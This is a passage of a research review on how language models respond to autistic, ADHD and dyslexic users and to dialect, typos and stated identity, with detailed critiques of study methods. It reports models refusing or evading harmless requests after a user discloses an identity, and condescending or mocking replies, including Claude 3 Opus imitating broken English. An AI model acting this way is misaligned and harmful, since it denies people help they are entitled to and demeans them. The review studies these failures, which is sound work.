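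Participants also noticed changes that the audit had not measured. Several liked the replies to autistic users because they were more specific and gave concrete steps. Others found the tone clinical, and one said the replies seemed to "imply the person is broken". Another noticed that in some examples the model praised neurotypical users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in, in effect advising them to mask. Participants were reacting to a handful of examples that the researchers chose, so their comments identify possible problems but don't show how common they are.

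Some participants became more sympathetic after reading a model's explanation. One had assumed that the reasoning behind a chart was condescending, and was surprised that the model had written about the autistic person's comfort. This may be a reason to trust the advice more, but it may also show that the explanations are persuasive. The required format put the decision before the rationale, so the explanation could be a justification that had little to do with the choice.

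Despite their criticisms, most participants said they would disclose autism if they asked a model for personal advice. One planned to tell ChatGPT immediately after the interview. Only one said he would not, because he thought disclosure might change how the model phrased its answer. The participants were eleven volunteers from mailing lists and Reddit, two of whom had never used a language model, so the interviews can't establish what autistic people in general want. But participants disagreed about the same advice, which shows that the cautious answer is neither right for all autistic people nor wrong for all of them.

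### When a difference is bias

A difference between the two sets of answers does not by itself show that disclosure harms anyone. People who mention autism when asking for advice usually do so because they expect it to matter, and Wohn and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring it entirely could be dismissive. Finding no difference would therefore not always be a good result.

An autism diagnosis mostly doesn't give the model a good reason to change its dating advice. Research that the team cites finds that autistic people are about as interested in romance as other people but have fewer opportunities and face more obstacles. More often advising them to stay home would reduce those opportunities further. The anxiety in the dilemma was also the same whether or not the user disclosed a diagnosis. The dating result therefore looks more like bias than the larger shift on social invitations does.

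Invitations are harder to judge. Many autistic people find social events exhausting, and someone who says they are already drained may be asking for permission to rest. A human friend might reasonably take autism into account, but would usually also know whether this person hates crowded bars or looks forward to them all week. The model has only the diagnosis, so it fills in the rest from its associations with autistic people in general. One participant described this as taking a statistic and smearing it across everybody.

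All advice to strangers relies on generalisations, which would be a good defence of the models if they had no way to learn more. In a real conversation, though, an assistant could ask whether the user is tired of people or just tired, or suggest going for an hour and leaving early. The experiment required the model to choose A or B, which excluded the answers that would best handle the uncertainty.

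Forced choices can also exaggerate how much advice changes. A model that rates two options almost equally may switch from one to the other after a slight nudge, whereas its ordinary reply would discuss both and shift only a little. Several participants preferred the ordinary replies to the charts, partly because they could see more of the reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure makes these models lean towards avoidance, but weaker evidence of how much a full reply would change. It also didn't count unrequested disclaimers, since the models could only choose A or B.

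Rho, who guided the research, told Petrova that "one user's bias could be another user's personalization". The interviews support this, but the question is still not a matter of taste. A reply can be based on what a user has said about their needs or on an assumption the user has had no chance to correct. A reply based on such an assumption may happen to suit the user. But if a model gives most autistic users the same cautious answer, it will reliably fail those who wanted encouragement, and anyone who consults it every week will keep meeting the same assumption.

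### Technical questions after a disclosure

Technical questions are a cleaner test because a diagnosis rarely gives a model reason to change the facts it presents. If the organ enthusiast opened her message with "I am autistic", she would still want the twelfth root of two in the answer. An assistant might reasonably format the explanation differently, but leaving out the mathematics would be patronizing.

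In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) put 500 questions, many at graduate level, to five open models, with and without a disability disclosure. The questions covered ten subjects. Ten of the 26 disclosures were short statements placed before the question, including "I am autistic", "I have ADHD" and "I have dyslexia". The other 16 came in an earlier exchange, such as a request for help with screen-reader settings, which the model answered before it received the technical question.

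In one example, a user asked about a screen reader and then requested a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, a standard formula for pricing financial options. The model had given a full derivation when the request came without the screen reader question, but this time it left out all the equations, compared options to insurance and offered to explain the mathematics if the user wanted it. The example concerns blindness and applies to neurodivergence only by analogy, but it shows the kind of change the researchers were looking for.

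Each pair of answers received one score for lost content and another for changes in tone. The content score gives 45 percent of its weight to mathematical notation and 30 percent to how many of the original answer's technical sentences have a close match in the new one. The rest comes from specialist vocabulary and words such as "therefore". The tone score counts analogies, phrases that signal simplification or doubt about the user's ability, offers to adjust the level, and greater use of "you". Some of these are poor signs of condescension, since a good explanation may well use an analogy and address the reader as "you".

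The average content loss across all disabilities was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is hard to know how much of this disclosure caused. The researchers generated one answer per condition, and even two answers to an identical question will differ. Their score for notation then counts losses but ignores gains:

Notation loss = max(0, 1 − density with disclosure / density without disclosure)

Suppose disclosure has no effect and a model's answers to a question vary randomly between densities of 8 and 10. The score records a loss of 0.2 when the answer with disclosure has the lower density, and 0 when it has the higher. If the two cases are equally common, the average loss is 0.1, which has nothing to do with disability. The score for matching sentences has a similar weakness, because a new answer to the same question would also leave some of the original sentences unmatched. A confidence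 interval that excludes zero is therefore weak evidence that disclosure has an effect. The researchers would need to measure how much loss occurs between pairs of answers without any disclosure.

Other results suggest that part of the effect is real. The answers scored at school grade 12.7 without disclosure and 11.8 with it on a standard readability formula, whose score can move in either direction. In 300 comparisons, 100 people with relevant backgrounds judged which answer gave better access to the subject, and they chose the one without disclosure 82 percent of the time. Some of the difference may still come from the earlier exchanges about accessibility, which did not precede the control answers.

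Upadhyay and colleagues compared responses to users who disclosed cognitive disabilities, mostly autism, ADHD and dyslexia, with responses to users who disclosed sensory or physical ones. This comparison is the most useful result for neurodivergent users because random variation should inflate both groups' scores by a similar amount. Lost content did not differ reliably between the groups. The tone score was 0.029 higher after cognitive disclosures, which is small on a scale from 0 to 1 but nearly half the average tone score of 0.062. So the models may talk down to neurodivergent users somewhat more than to blind or deaf users without giving them less information.

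Even this comparison is somewhat hard to interpret, because the cognitive group also included intellectual disability. Some of the group's earlier exchanges also contained a request that could reasonably apply to later answers, such as a user with executive dysfunction asking for a project in tiny steps. If the next answer is also simpler, the model may be following a preference the user stated. The researchers therefore treat the result as exploratory.

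### ADHD, dyslexia and newer models

Experiments on disclosure have mostly concerned autism. Upadhyay and colleagues included ADHD and dyslexia but pooled them with other cognitive disclosures in their main comparison, so it is unclear whether either has a distinct effect on answers. The autism results on social advice may not apply to these conditions. Stereotypes about ADHD, for example, are different, and a model that associates ADHD with impulsiveness might warn users against quick decisions but still encourage them to go to a party.

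Newer models have replaced all six that Wohn and colleagues audited, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on the replacements. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* examines two more recent models, but puts the user's profile in a system prompt instead of the user's message. Newer models may well give more balanced advice, especially if they reason before answering, but this is a guess because the dilemmas have not been rerun on them, as far as published work shows.

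The closest evidence on later commercial models is a small probe by Upadhyay and colleagues of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, all since replaced. The team tested five commercial versions on 66 combinations of question and disclosure that had produced large changes in the open models. Five of the 30 worst results followed an ADHD disclosure, including answers from GPT-5.2 about art and from Gemini 3 about mathematics. The probe suggests that the problem persisted in stronger models. It can't show how common the problem was, because the team chose cases where it was likely to appear.

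### Personas and refusals

A bare statement such as "I am autistic" is also artificial, because people more often mention a diagnosis alongside their job, hobbies or family. Hoehn and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *On Speakers' Identities, Autism Self-Disclosures and LLM-Powered Robots* by using self-descriptions from autistic people. They removed the disclosure from descriptions that mentioned neurodivergence and added one to those that didn't, so that every persona had a disclosed version and a masked version.

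Four open models (two from Mistral, plus Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) then completed three tasks for each version. They wrote a short story about the person, wrote dialogues between the person and a baker or doctor, and answered questions on 100 health topics using an open-access book. The baker and doctor make a useful comparison because a diagnosis may matter at a medical appointment but has little bearing on buying bread. Only the health questions resemble an assistant answering a user, since the stories and dialogues mainly show how a model portrays an autistic person.

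Some of the models refused to complete the task for some personas. Refusing is harder to defend than giving cautious advice, because withholding an answer can't be called personalization. It also pressures people to hide their diagnosis, since leaving it out may be the easiest way to get an answer.

Evidence about users who disclose a mental illness applies to neurodivergence only by analogy. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gave models tasks with no information about the user, with a generic biography, or with a biography that also mentioned a mental health condition. Several models refused harmless tasks more often when given information about the user. The effect was clearest when the biography mentioned a mental health condition, but even a generic biography could make a model more cautious.

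That finding raises a doubt about every experiment that compares disclosure with no disclosure, because part of the change may come from the user saying anything personal at all. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), an audit of replies to people in distress, addresses this by including users who say "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher" alongside those who disclose that they are disabled or belong to another marginalised group.

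Wohn and colleagues did not test a neutral disclosure of this kind, but their trait conditions partly serve the same purpose. The models advised users who called themselves extroverted or outgoing to decline invitations in 19 percent of answers, compared with 35 percent for users who said nothing about themselves. Personal information in general therefore doesn't make these models more likely to recommend declining. A neutral statement would still be useful for interpreting smaller shifts, such as the seven-point change on confrontation, because adding any extra sentence could account for much of the difference.

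## Experiments on dialect, errors and writing style

Most experiments on writing style concern dialects, second-language English or typing errors, so they apply to neurodivergent users only by analogy. They are still useful because they test whether a model answers differently when the same request is written differently.

### The missing direct test

A direct test would compare how an assistant replies to real messages from autistic, ADHD or dyslexic people who hadn't mentioned a diagnosis and to similar messages from neurotypical people. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Experiments on disclosure, such as the one by Upadhyay and colleagues, can't replace it because they leave the style of the request unchanged.

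In the closest available test, Chambers and Kelley ran an AI-text detector on Reddit posts and found that it flagged posts from autism forums slightly more often than posts from a general group. After they adjusted for post length, word and sentence length, and how predictable the wording was, the odds of a flag were still about 25 percent higher for posts from autism forums, and about 50 percent higher when every post had exactly 300 words. The difference probably came from something the researchers hadn't measured. This may have been subject rather than style, because they removed posts that mentioned autism from the general group but not from the autism group. The test also doesn't show how assistants respond to users, because a detector only classifies text.

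In the same study, posts from autism forums were no more predictable in wording or uniform in sentence length than the others. Detectors also wrongly flag second-language writers more often, and earlier research links this to those two traits, but that explanation doesn't work for autistic writers.

Asking a model to imitate neurodivergent writing won't fill this gap either. When Rizvi and colleagues asked models to rewrite text in an autistic voice and a neurotypical voice, most produced nearly the same text for both. Only Dolphin Mistral produced clearly different content, and it did so by inventing material that matched stereotypes of each audience. An assistant's replies to such text would mostly show how it responds to the stereotype.

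### Prejudice against dialects

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews the best-known early work on dialect, by Hofmann and colleagues (2024). They found that language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but made negative judgements when only the features of African American English hinted at the writer's race, including in hypothetical decisions about jobs and criminal convictions. The gap was wider in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training had apparently taught these models to speak well of a named group without removing their negative associations with its dialect.

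These experiments give good reason to suspect that a model could be polite about autism and still respond badly to autistic writing. But they asked models to judge writers rather than help them.

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues collected letters, text messages and online posts in standard American English, standard British English and eight non-standard varieties, including Indian, Jamaican, Nigerian and Scottish English. GPT-3.5 answered each message, and native speakers of each variety rated the answers on five-point scales. On average, they rated replies to the non-standard varieties 15 percent more condescending, 25 percent more demeaning and 19 percent more stereotyping than replies to the two standard ones. They also rated GPT-3.5's understanding of the non-standard messages 9 percent lower. Condescension ratings were higher for all eight varieties,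 particularly Jamaican and Singaporean English.

Of all the research on style, this study comes closest to measuring patronizing replies, because people judged the tone of answers to real writing. But it didn't use matched pairs. The Singaporean material came from text messages and the Indian material from letters, so the messages differed in much besides dialect. Each variety also had its own raters, and different groups may use a five-point scale differently. The gap in condescension is also fairly small in absolute terms. If replies to standard English averaged 2 points out of 5, for example, the others would average 2.3. Raters also found replies to most other varieties about 10 percent more respectful than replies to standard American English, which is hard to explain if the model is simply contemptuous of those varieties. The researchers suggest that some raters may have taken the model's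 standard English as a sign of respect.

When GPT-3.5 was told to match the user's style, its replies were 9 percent more stereotyping and showed 6 percent less understanding of the message. GPT-4 understood messages better than GPT-3.5 when both imitated the user, but its replies were 18 percent more stereotyping. Speakers disagreed about the results. A Singaporean rater called one exaggerated reply "slightly cringeworthy", while a Nigerian rater was glad that ChatGPT almost responded "like people like me". By analogy, an assistant that tried to sound autistic for an autistic user could easily produce a caricature. The raters saw GPT-4's replies only when it was imitating them, so the study doesn't show whether its ordinary replies were condescending.

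### Users with stated biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested how models treat users with limited English or little education. They put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about science and others about common misconceptions. The biographies stated the user's background, so this experiment is closer to the experiments on autism disclosure than to a test of writing style.

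Claude 3 Opus refused to answer less-educated non-native speakers almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.61 percent when the prompt included no user biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 44 percent of those to less-educated users and under 1 percent of those to highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English. In others, Claude declined because the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

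GPT-4 refused the same users 0.03 percent of the time and Llama 3 8B refused them 1.83 percent of the time, both slightly less often than they refused users without a biography. So not all language models in 2024 were more likely to refuse people who seemed uneducated. All three models, however, did significantly worse on the questions about misconceptions when the biography described someone with less education or limited English.

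The biographies may have exaggerated these effects. A language model wrote most of them, and the researchers acknowledge that such biographies tend to be caricatures. Few people describe their village before asking a science question, but a stored profile could add similar details to every question.

### Typing errors and tone in patient messages

Medical advice is a good test of style because a misspelling shouldn't change whether someone needs a doctor. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 messages from patients and altered each one in nine ways while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, changed all the letters to lower case or capitals, and swapped or removed references to gender. They also had a model write an uncertain version, with hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of", and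 a more colourful one, with exclamations and words such as "really". Four models, including GPT-4, then answered the messages, and the researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

The researchers subtracted the changes that came from rerunning the original message, a control that Upadhyay and colleagues lacked. The table gives the remaining effect on advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

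| Alteration | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The last column shows errors judged against clinicians' answers, which existed for only 60 to 80 percent of the messages, so its figures can be higher than those in the previous column.

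MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home. The paper's figure of about 7 percentage points counts changes in both directions, and changes towards home care rose by only about 4.6 points. Typos changed the advice 7 points more often than a rerun did, but only about 1 of those points was a move towards managing at home, and that was not statistically significant. The other 6 were presumably moves towards more medical care. With lower-case letters, by contrast, most of the extra changes were towards home care.

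The researchers interpret the results as brittleness and don't expect any particular alteration to push advice reliably one way. The results therefore don't show that models dismiss people who make typing errors, or that they fuss over them. A dyslexic patient whose messages resembled the altered ones might get less consistent advice, which is a real harm but different from being patronized.

The researchers also altered 1,333 medical cases, mostly from licensing-exam questions, and had the models diagnose them. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, both in written cases and in simulated conversations. Typos, capital letters and a change in the patient's gender all lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount. This suggests that the models do best on text that closely resembles what they learned from, perhaps including the exam questions themselves, and slightly worse on almost any variation.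 If they had been drawing conclusions about the kind of person who makes typos, one would expect typos to lower accuracy more than the other changes did.

### Comparing models with medical students

The effect of style on models would be less worrying if it affected human readers too. In a follow-up study, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave cases to four models and 36 medical students, whom they call clinicians. They concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'. Ghassemi, the senior researcher, told MIT News that "large language models are fragile to changes that human clinicians are not".

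The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because of how the researchers measured stability. They used mutual information, which measures how much the decision about the original message tells you about the decision about the altered one:

Mutual information = sum over a and b of P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here a is the yes-or-no decision about the original message, and b is the yes-or-no decision about the altered one. A higher score is meant to indicate a more stable decision-maker, but one who nearly always gives the same answer scores close to zero even if altering the message never changes the decision, because there is hardly any variation to predict.

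For example, suppose a model advises 2 percent of patients to manage at home and never changes its advice when the style changes. Its score is about 0.10, using natural logarithms. A student who advises 40 percent of patients to manage at home and reverses one decision in ten scores about 0.35, and so wrongly appears more stable than the model. The models in the study were close to this example, because they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource. The measure is therefore unreliable for at least two of the three questions.

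The study's design also favours the models, because no student saw two versions of the same case. The students' scores therefore include ordinary disagreement between different people, which makes them look less stable than any one student would be. People may still be steadier than models when style changes, but these numbers aren't enough to establish it.

Changes in presentation also affected the students. When they read a GPT-4 summary instead of the original case, they recommended managing at home over 30 percent more often, while the models' advice barely changed on average. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms, in which case the students were responding to missing information rather than style.

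### Stated identity and dialect compared

The biography and dialect experiments don't show whether a model reacts more to what users say about themselves or to how they write. To compare these effects, Haq and Saldías asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. In three conditions, the user said he was Black, white or Singaporean and gave his occupation. In the other three, he said nothing about himself and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

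Haq and Saldías found that stating an identity raised refusals and writing in dialect lowered them. Qwen never refused, so the result comes entirely from Gemma. A user who said he was Black was 7.5 percentage points more likely to be refused than one who said he was white. Of 1,743 failures to complete a sentence, only 38 were explicit refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full text.

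| How the user presented himself | Evasive replies | Share of 2,219 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that he was Black | 630 | 28% |
| Wrote in African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Wrote in standard English with no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Wrote in Singaporean English | 16 | 1% |

Most of the apparent benefit of dialect came from having no biography. In the control condition, which had no biographies, African American English produced slightly more evasions than standard English, and only Singaporean English produced fewer. The white and Singaporean biographies account for the remaining 848 evasions, an average of about 19 percent each. A model that requests the full text of an unfinished sentence may also have misunderstood the task rather than acted cautiously, and a biography might add to the misunderstanding because it makes the message look like the start of a conversation.

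The experiment also used a single sentence of instructions to represent each dialect. Repeating that sentence over thousands of topics gives a precise estimate of how Gemma reacts to it, but little evidence of how Gemma would react to other sentences in the same dialect, let alone to a native speaker's ordinary writing.

Answers to the dialect instructions were also slightly more negative about their subjects, and some were more direct. In answers about one politician, users who stated a minority identity got vague phrases about legal trouble or misused funds, while those who wrote in dialect were told about his conviction or time in prison. Haq and Saldías worry that dialect speakers receive less protection from harsh content, but here the blunter answers were also more informative. Another reply, to the user who said he was Black, ended with an offer to elaborate and good wishes for his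 sales work, although he had asked for one short sentence. This is only one example, but it resembles the unrequested friendliness that some neurodivergent users might find patronizing.

*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split on newer models with a different kind of signal. The study gave three open models 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. The community's vocabulary and the fears people described often implied that the writer was vulnerable. Even so, high-risk answers were about twice as common when the question was sent alone as when it came with a short biography. Stating an eating disorder in the biography raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points out of 100, roughly the same as lowering one or two of the seven kinds of risk by one level.

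Unlike autism, an eating disorder is an illness that can call for a more protective answer, so the comparison extends only to which signals models respond to. These models missed implied vulnerability even when the cues were fairly strong and noticing them would have helped, which counts somewhat against the idea that models readily infer a condition from someone's writing. Wohn and colleagues did find an effect for autism when the diagnosis was stated, which made advice more cautious.

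### Mirroring the user's writing

A model can also give some users worse answers by matching the quality of their prompts, without inferring anything about them. In September 2026, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens tested this in *Lost in Translation*, using requests that real people had sent to chatbots for help with writing. They had a model translate Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, controlling five dimensions: content (relevance and development of ideas), organization (order and coherence), vocabulary (range and choice of words), language use (grammar) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting). Then 34 open models answered 5,000 of these prompts.

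The models largely did not copy misspellings or grammatical mistakes. They did mirror the prompt's content, organization and vocabulary, so a poorly organized request tended to get a less well organized reply. The limited copying of errors fits an earlier result from Fleisig and colleagues, who counted distinctive features of each dialect in GPT-3.5's replies. The replies kept 2 to 16 percent of these features for the eight non-standard varieties, compared with 72 to 78 percent for the standard ones.

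Overall answer quality also fell. Each one-point drop in a dimension, on a four-point scale, was associated with a drop of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, on a five-point scale. Going from the best to the worst level on a single dimension would correspond to a drop of 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. These differences are modest for any one answer, but someone who usually writes this way would encounter them repeatedly.

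Some of this loss has little to do with style. A prompt that scores low on content develops its ideas less, so the model has less information to use. Mechanics is a better test of style because spelling and punctuation errors usually leave the request intact, and it had one of the larger effects on quality. The translations also lost a little meaning, scoring 4.13 out of 5 when people checked 100 of them. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55). It saw a clean translation of each request, which should have kept it from marking down an answer because of how the prompt was written.

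Mirroring could help some neurodivergent users and harm others, because people don't always want to read the kind of prose they write. The organ enthusiast writes in precise terms and sets out her figures in order, so a model that mirrors her would probably give a precise and orderly answer. Someone with ADHD who sends four half-finished thoughts might get an equally disorganized reply, even though they asked in order to organize those thoughts. The second case deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of adapting to users.

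### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things. A yes-or-no answer can't show condescension, and a completed sentence about politics is unlikely to recommend a therapist. Fleisig and colleagues found condescension partly because they asked people to rate the tone of full replies. Studies that counted refusals or medical decisions could have missed it. None of these studies measured whether an ordinary question drew an unrequested comment on the user's wellbeing, the failure in the organ example.

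The results depend more on whether the model is told about a user's identity or only sees a change in writing style. Statements about identity tended to produce caution or refusals, as in the experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues and by Haq and Saldías. Changes in style led to less consistent advice, lower-quality answers or a worse tone. The best evidence that style alone makes a model more protective is the effect of typos on medical advice, but lower-case letters made the same advice less protective. If neurodivergent style affects models as the styles in these experiments did, a user who doesn't mention a diagnosis is more likely to get a slightly worse or less consistent answer than an overcautious one.

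The age of the models is a less satisfying explanation. Hofmann and colleagues found a wider gap between named and implied race in newer models, and GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at understanding dialect but worse at avoiding stereotypes. The 2026 studies still found differences. Models of the same age also behaved very differently, as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 did with less-educated users, so how a company trains its models probably matters more than when it released them. All of the 2026 experiments described here used open models, and the earlier ones used commercial models that have since been replaced, so none of them can show how often the leading commercial assistants make these mistakes today.

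### What could apply to neurodivergent style

Sensitivity to unusual text is the mechanism most likely to carry over to neurodivergent users, because a model can do worse on text unlike its training data without recognising the writer as neurodivergent. Dyslexic misspellings and missing punctuation could both cause such errors. Autistic adults' writing gives less reason for concern, since posts from autism forums were about as predictable to a language model as other posts. Mirroring should also carry over, because a model that follows a prompt's organisation will do so whoever wrote it.

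Reactions to emotional tone could also affect neurodivergent users, though this would depend more on the message than on the group the writer belongs to. Colourful language changed medical advice more than any other alteration did. Someone with ADHD who writes excitedly might see the same effect, but so might an excited neurotypical person. A long, literal message about gear ratios is intense in a different way, and nobody has tested whether models treat the two kinds of intensity alike.

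Prejudice about a group is a less likely explanation. A model can apply its associations with autistic people only if it connects the writing with autism. African American English has distinctive, well-documented grammar, but the differences between autistic and non-autistic writing are small and inconsistent. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), eight models had to predict traits such as a user's gender and education from business questions, and they gave a definite answer in up to 97 percent of cases. But the models were again told to guess, and autism was not one of the traits.

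Some evidence suggests that a model's guess about who a user is can go along with different treatment. Gourabathina and colleagues removed references to gender from patient messages and asked each model whether the patient was a man or a woman. The models' medical advice differed between the patients they took for men and those they took for women, but the two groups may also have had different medical problems. A model could also respond worse to a style without linking it to any group, for example if it had learned that formal, literal messages come from unfriendly people.

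The scarcity of dialect in training data probably doesn't extend to most autistic writing. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters remove it as low-quality or toxic. They also cite evidence that the reward models used in later training tend to score the dialect lower. Autistic people mostly write in the standard language of wherever they live, so a filter for bad grammar probably wouldn't single out their posts. It might remove more text by dyslexic writers because of their spelling, but this is a guess.

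Claude's refusal of a villager and Gemma's evasion of a Black user's request both depended on a biography that stated the user's identity. Someone who never mentions autism avoids that kind of response, unless a stored profile includes the diagnosis.

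## Tests of disability bias in language models

The experiments described so far compare how models answer different users. In other tests, disability is the subject of the conversation. Researchers ask a model about disabled people, or show it a statement about them and ask whether the statement is ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people.

These tests don't measure how a model treats a disabled user. Suppose the organ enthusiast tells two assistants that she is autistic and then asks about her gear ratios. The first assistant spots insults to autistic people and advises museums well on welcoming them, but it answers her by explaining what a gear is and suggesting a break. The second leaves autism out of its advice to museums and wrongly flags "aspie", a word some autistic people use for themselves, as an insult. But it gives her the twelfth root of two and doesn't comment on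 her wellbeing. The first assistant would do better on most of the tests below, even though it treats her worse. Most of these results are therefore evidence only by analogy of how models treat neurodivergent users.

The earliest tests examined associations between words. Many used embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study that found implicit disability bias in both embeddings and transformers, the type of model behind today's assistants. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) cites a 2020 finding that toxicity classifiers, programs that detect abusive text, gave overly negative scores to text that mentioned disability. Such associations may influence what an assistant writes, but they don't show how it would respond to a user.

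### Questions with and without a disability

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It compared their answers to 234 neutral questions with their answers to 2,106 versions that mentioned a disability, nine for each question. The questions covered education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. In one pair, the neutral question is how to plan an emergency fund, and the other version adds "as a person with Speech Impairments".

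Panda and colleagues scored each answer in three ways. VADER, a word-list program, measured whether the tone was positive or negative. Regard, a classifier, measured how favourably the answer portrayed people, which the researchers treat as a sign of stereotyping. An LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' answers) rated relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. The researchers conclude that mentioning a disability led to a more negative tone, more stereotyping and more factual errors.

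Averaged over the 21 models, the disability version scored lower in about 55 percent of pairs for tone, 55 percent for portrayal and 40 percent for quality. These figures look worse than they are because of how the researchers calculated them:

Reported figure = share of pairs in which (neutral score − disability score) ≥ 0.05 × neutral score

Like the notation score that Upadhyay and colleagues used, this formula counts only losses, so up to half of the pairs could count as worse through random variation alone. The figures also don't measure the size of a drop, though the researchers sometimes read them as if they did. For example, they describe answers about hearing impairments as over 67 percent more negative, when the figure means that 67 percent of those answers scored lower.

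Separate tests on the average scores found a statistically significant drop on all three measures in every model, so mentioning a disability probably had some effect. Some of the mistakes were clearly real. When asked how film festivals could include film-makers with vision impairments, Llama 3.1 8B recommended captions and sign-language interpreters. It also described six ordinary credit cards as offering mental health programmes that apparently don't exist.

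The drop in quality is harder to interpret, because the judge used different instructions for neutral and disability answers. It assessed neutral answers against general good practice in design and usability, and disability answers against accessibility standards and the need for "disability-specific accommodations". The sample review gave a score of 8 out of 10 in the neutral instructions and 7 in the disability instructions, which could itself have contributed to the difference in scores. The judge agreed closely with human raters, but the raters had followed the same instructions as the judge.

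The disability instructions could also penalize equal treatment. Someone with a speech impairment can plan an emergency fund much as anyone else would, so the best answer may be the neutral one. The judge could mark that answer down for being too general. A model could then raise its score by relating every answer to the user's disability, even when it was irrelevant.

### Which disabilities models leave out

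None of AccessEval's nine categories is called neurodivergence. Dash and colleagues, who use the same nine, place dyslexia under learning disorders, and autism and ADHD under sensory processing and cognitive disorders. AccessEval's sample questions name the category instead of a diagnosis, so a model may have answered questions about "cognitive disorders" with no indication that the term included autism.

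Dash and colleagues tested whether models mention these groups without being reminded of them. They asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible to disabled people. GPT-4.1 then recorded which of the nine categories each answer covered and scored the detail from 0 to 3. A score of 3 required several concrete examples, such as screen readers, braille devices and tactile maps for vision.

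The table shows results from both studies for five of the nine categories. The first three columns of figures give the share of AccessEval pairs in which the disability version scored lower. The last two give averages over the 17 models that Dash and colleagues tested.

| Category | Worse portrayal | Worse tone | Worse quality | Answers covering it | Answers with top detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
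| Vision | 61% | 52% | 37% | 84% | 23% |
| Mobility | 63% | 62% | 42% | 81% | 19% |
| Speech | 56% | 60% | 48% | 24% | 1% |
| Learning (includes dyslexia) | 59% | 49% | 37% | 55% | 1% |
| Sensory and cognitive (includes autism and ADHD) | 52% | 56% | 36% | 56% | 1% |

The category that includes autism and ADHD had the smallest share of lower quality scores in AccessEval, although three others were within about a percentage point of it. In Dash and colleagues' figures, it was the fourth most often covered of nine groups, although they list it among the underserved ones. Only 7 of 595 answers discussed it in depth, compared with 135 for vision. A manager who asked one of these models how to make an office accessible would probably read about ramps and screen readers, and perhaps a passing mention of autism, but little about noise or written instructions.

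The limit on answer length may explain some of this. The researchers capped answers at 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words, which leaves about 40 words for each of the nine categories. When they gave four models a prompt that listed all nine and asked for practical advice on each, average coverage rose by only three to five percentage points. Leaving autism out of general advice is also a different failure from patronizing an autistic user, and a model could correct the omission by mentioning autism where nobody needs it.

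### Recognizing anti-autistic language

A model that can't recognize prejudice against autistic people might repeat it to them. To test whether models can recognize it, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit for *AUTALIC*, along with the surrounding sentences. Nine trained annotators, at least three of them neurodivergent, labelled the sentences. Three annotators judged each one, and the majority label became the reference answer.

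About 10 percent of the sentences were ultimately labeled "ableist". A program that labeled every sentence harmless would be right about 90 percent of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a model's skill. The annotators often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many disagreements arose because the judgment depended on who was speaking. For example, a remark about "high-functioning" autism may be demeaning from a stranger but not from an autistic person asking for advice.

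*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) found that four language models could not reliably identify the ableist sentences in its dataset. A model's disagreement with the majority label is not always an error, though, because its answer may sometimes match a reasonable minority view. According to the paper, the dataset mainly reflects American usage on Reddit and may not suit other countries or platforms.

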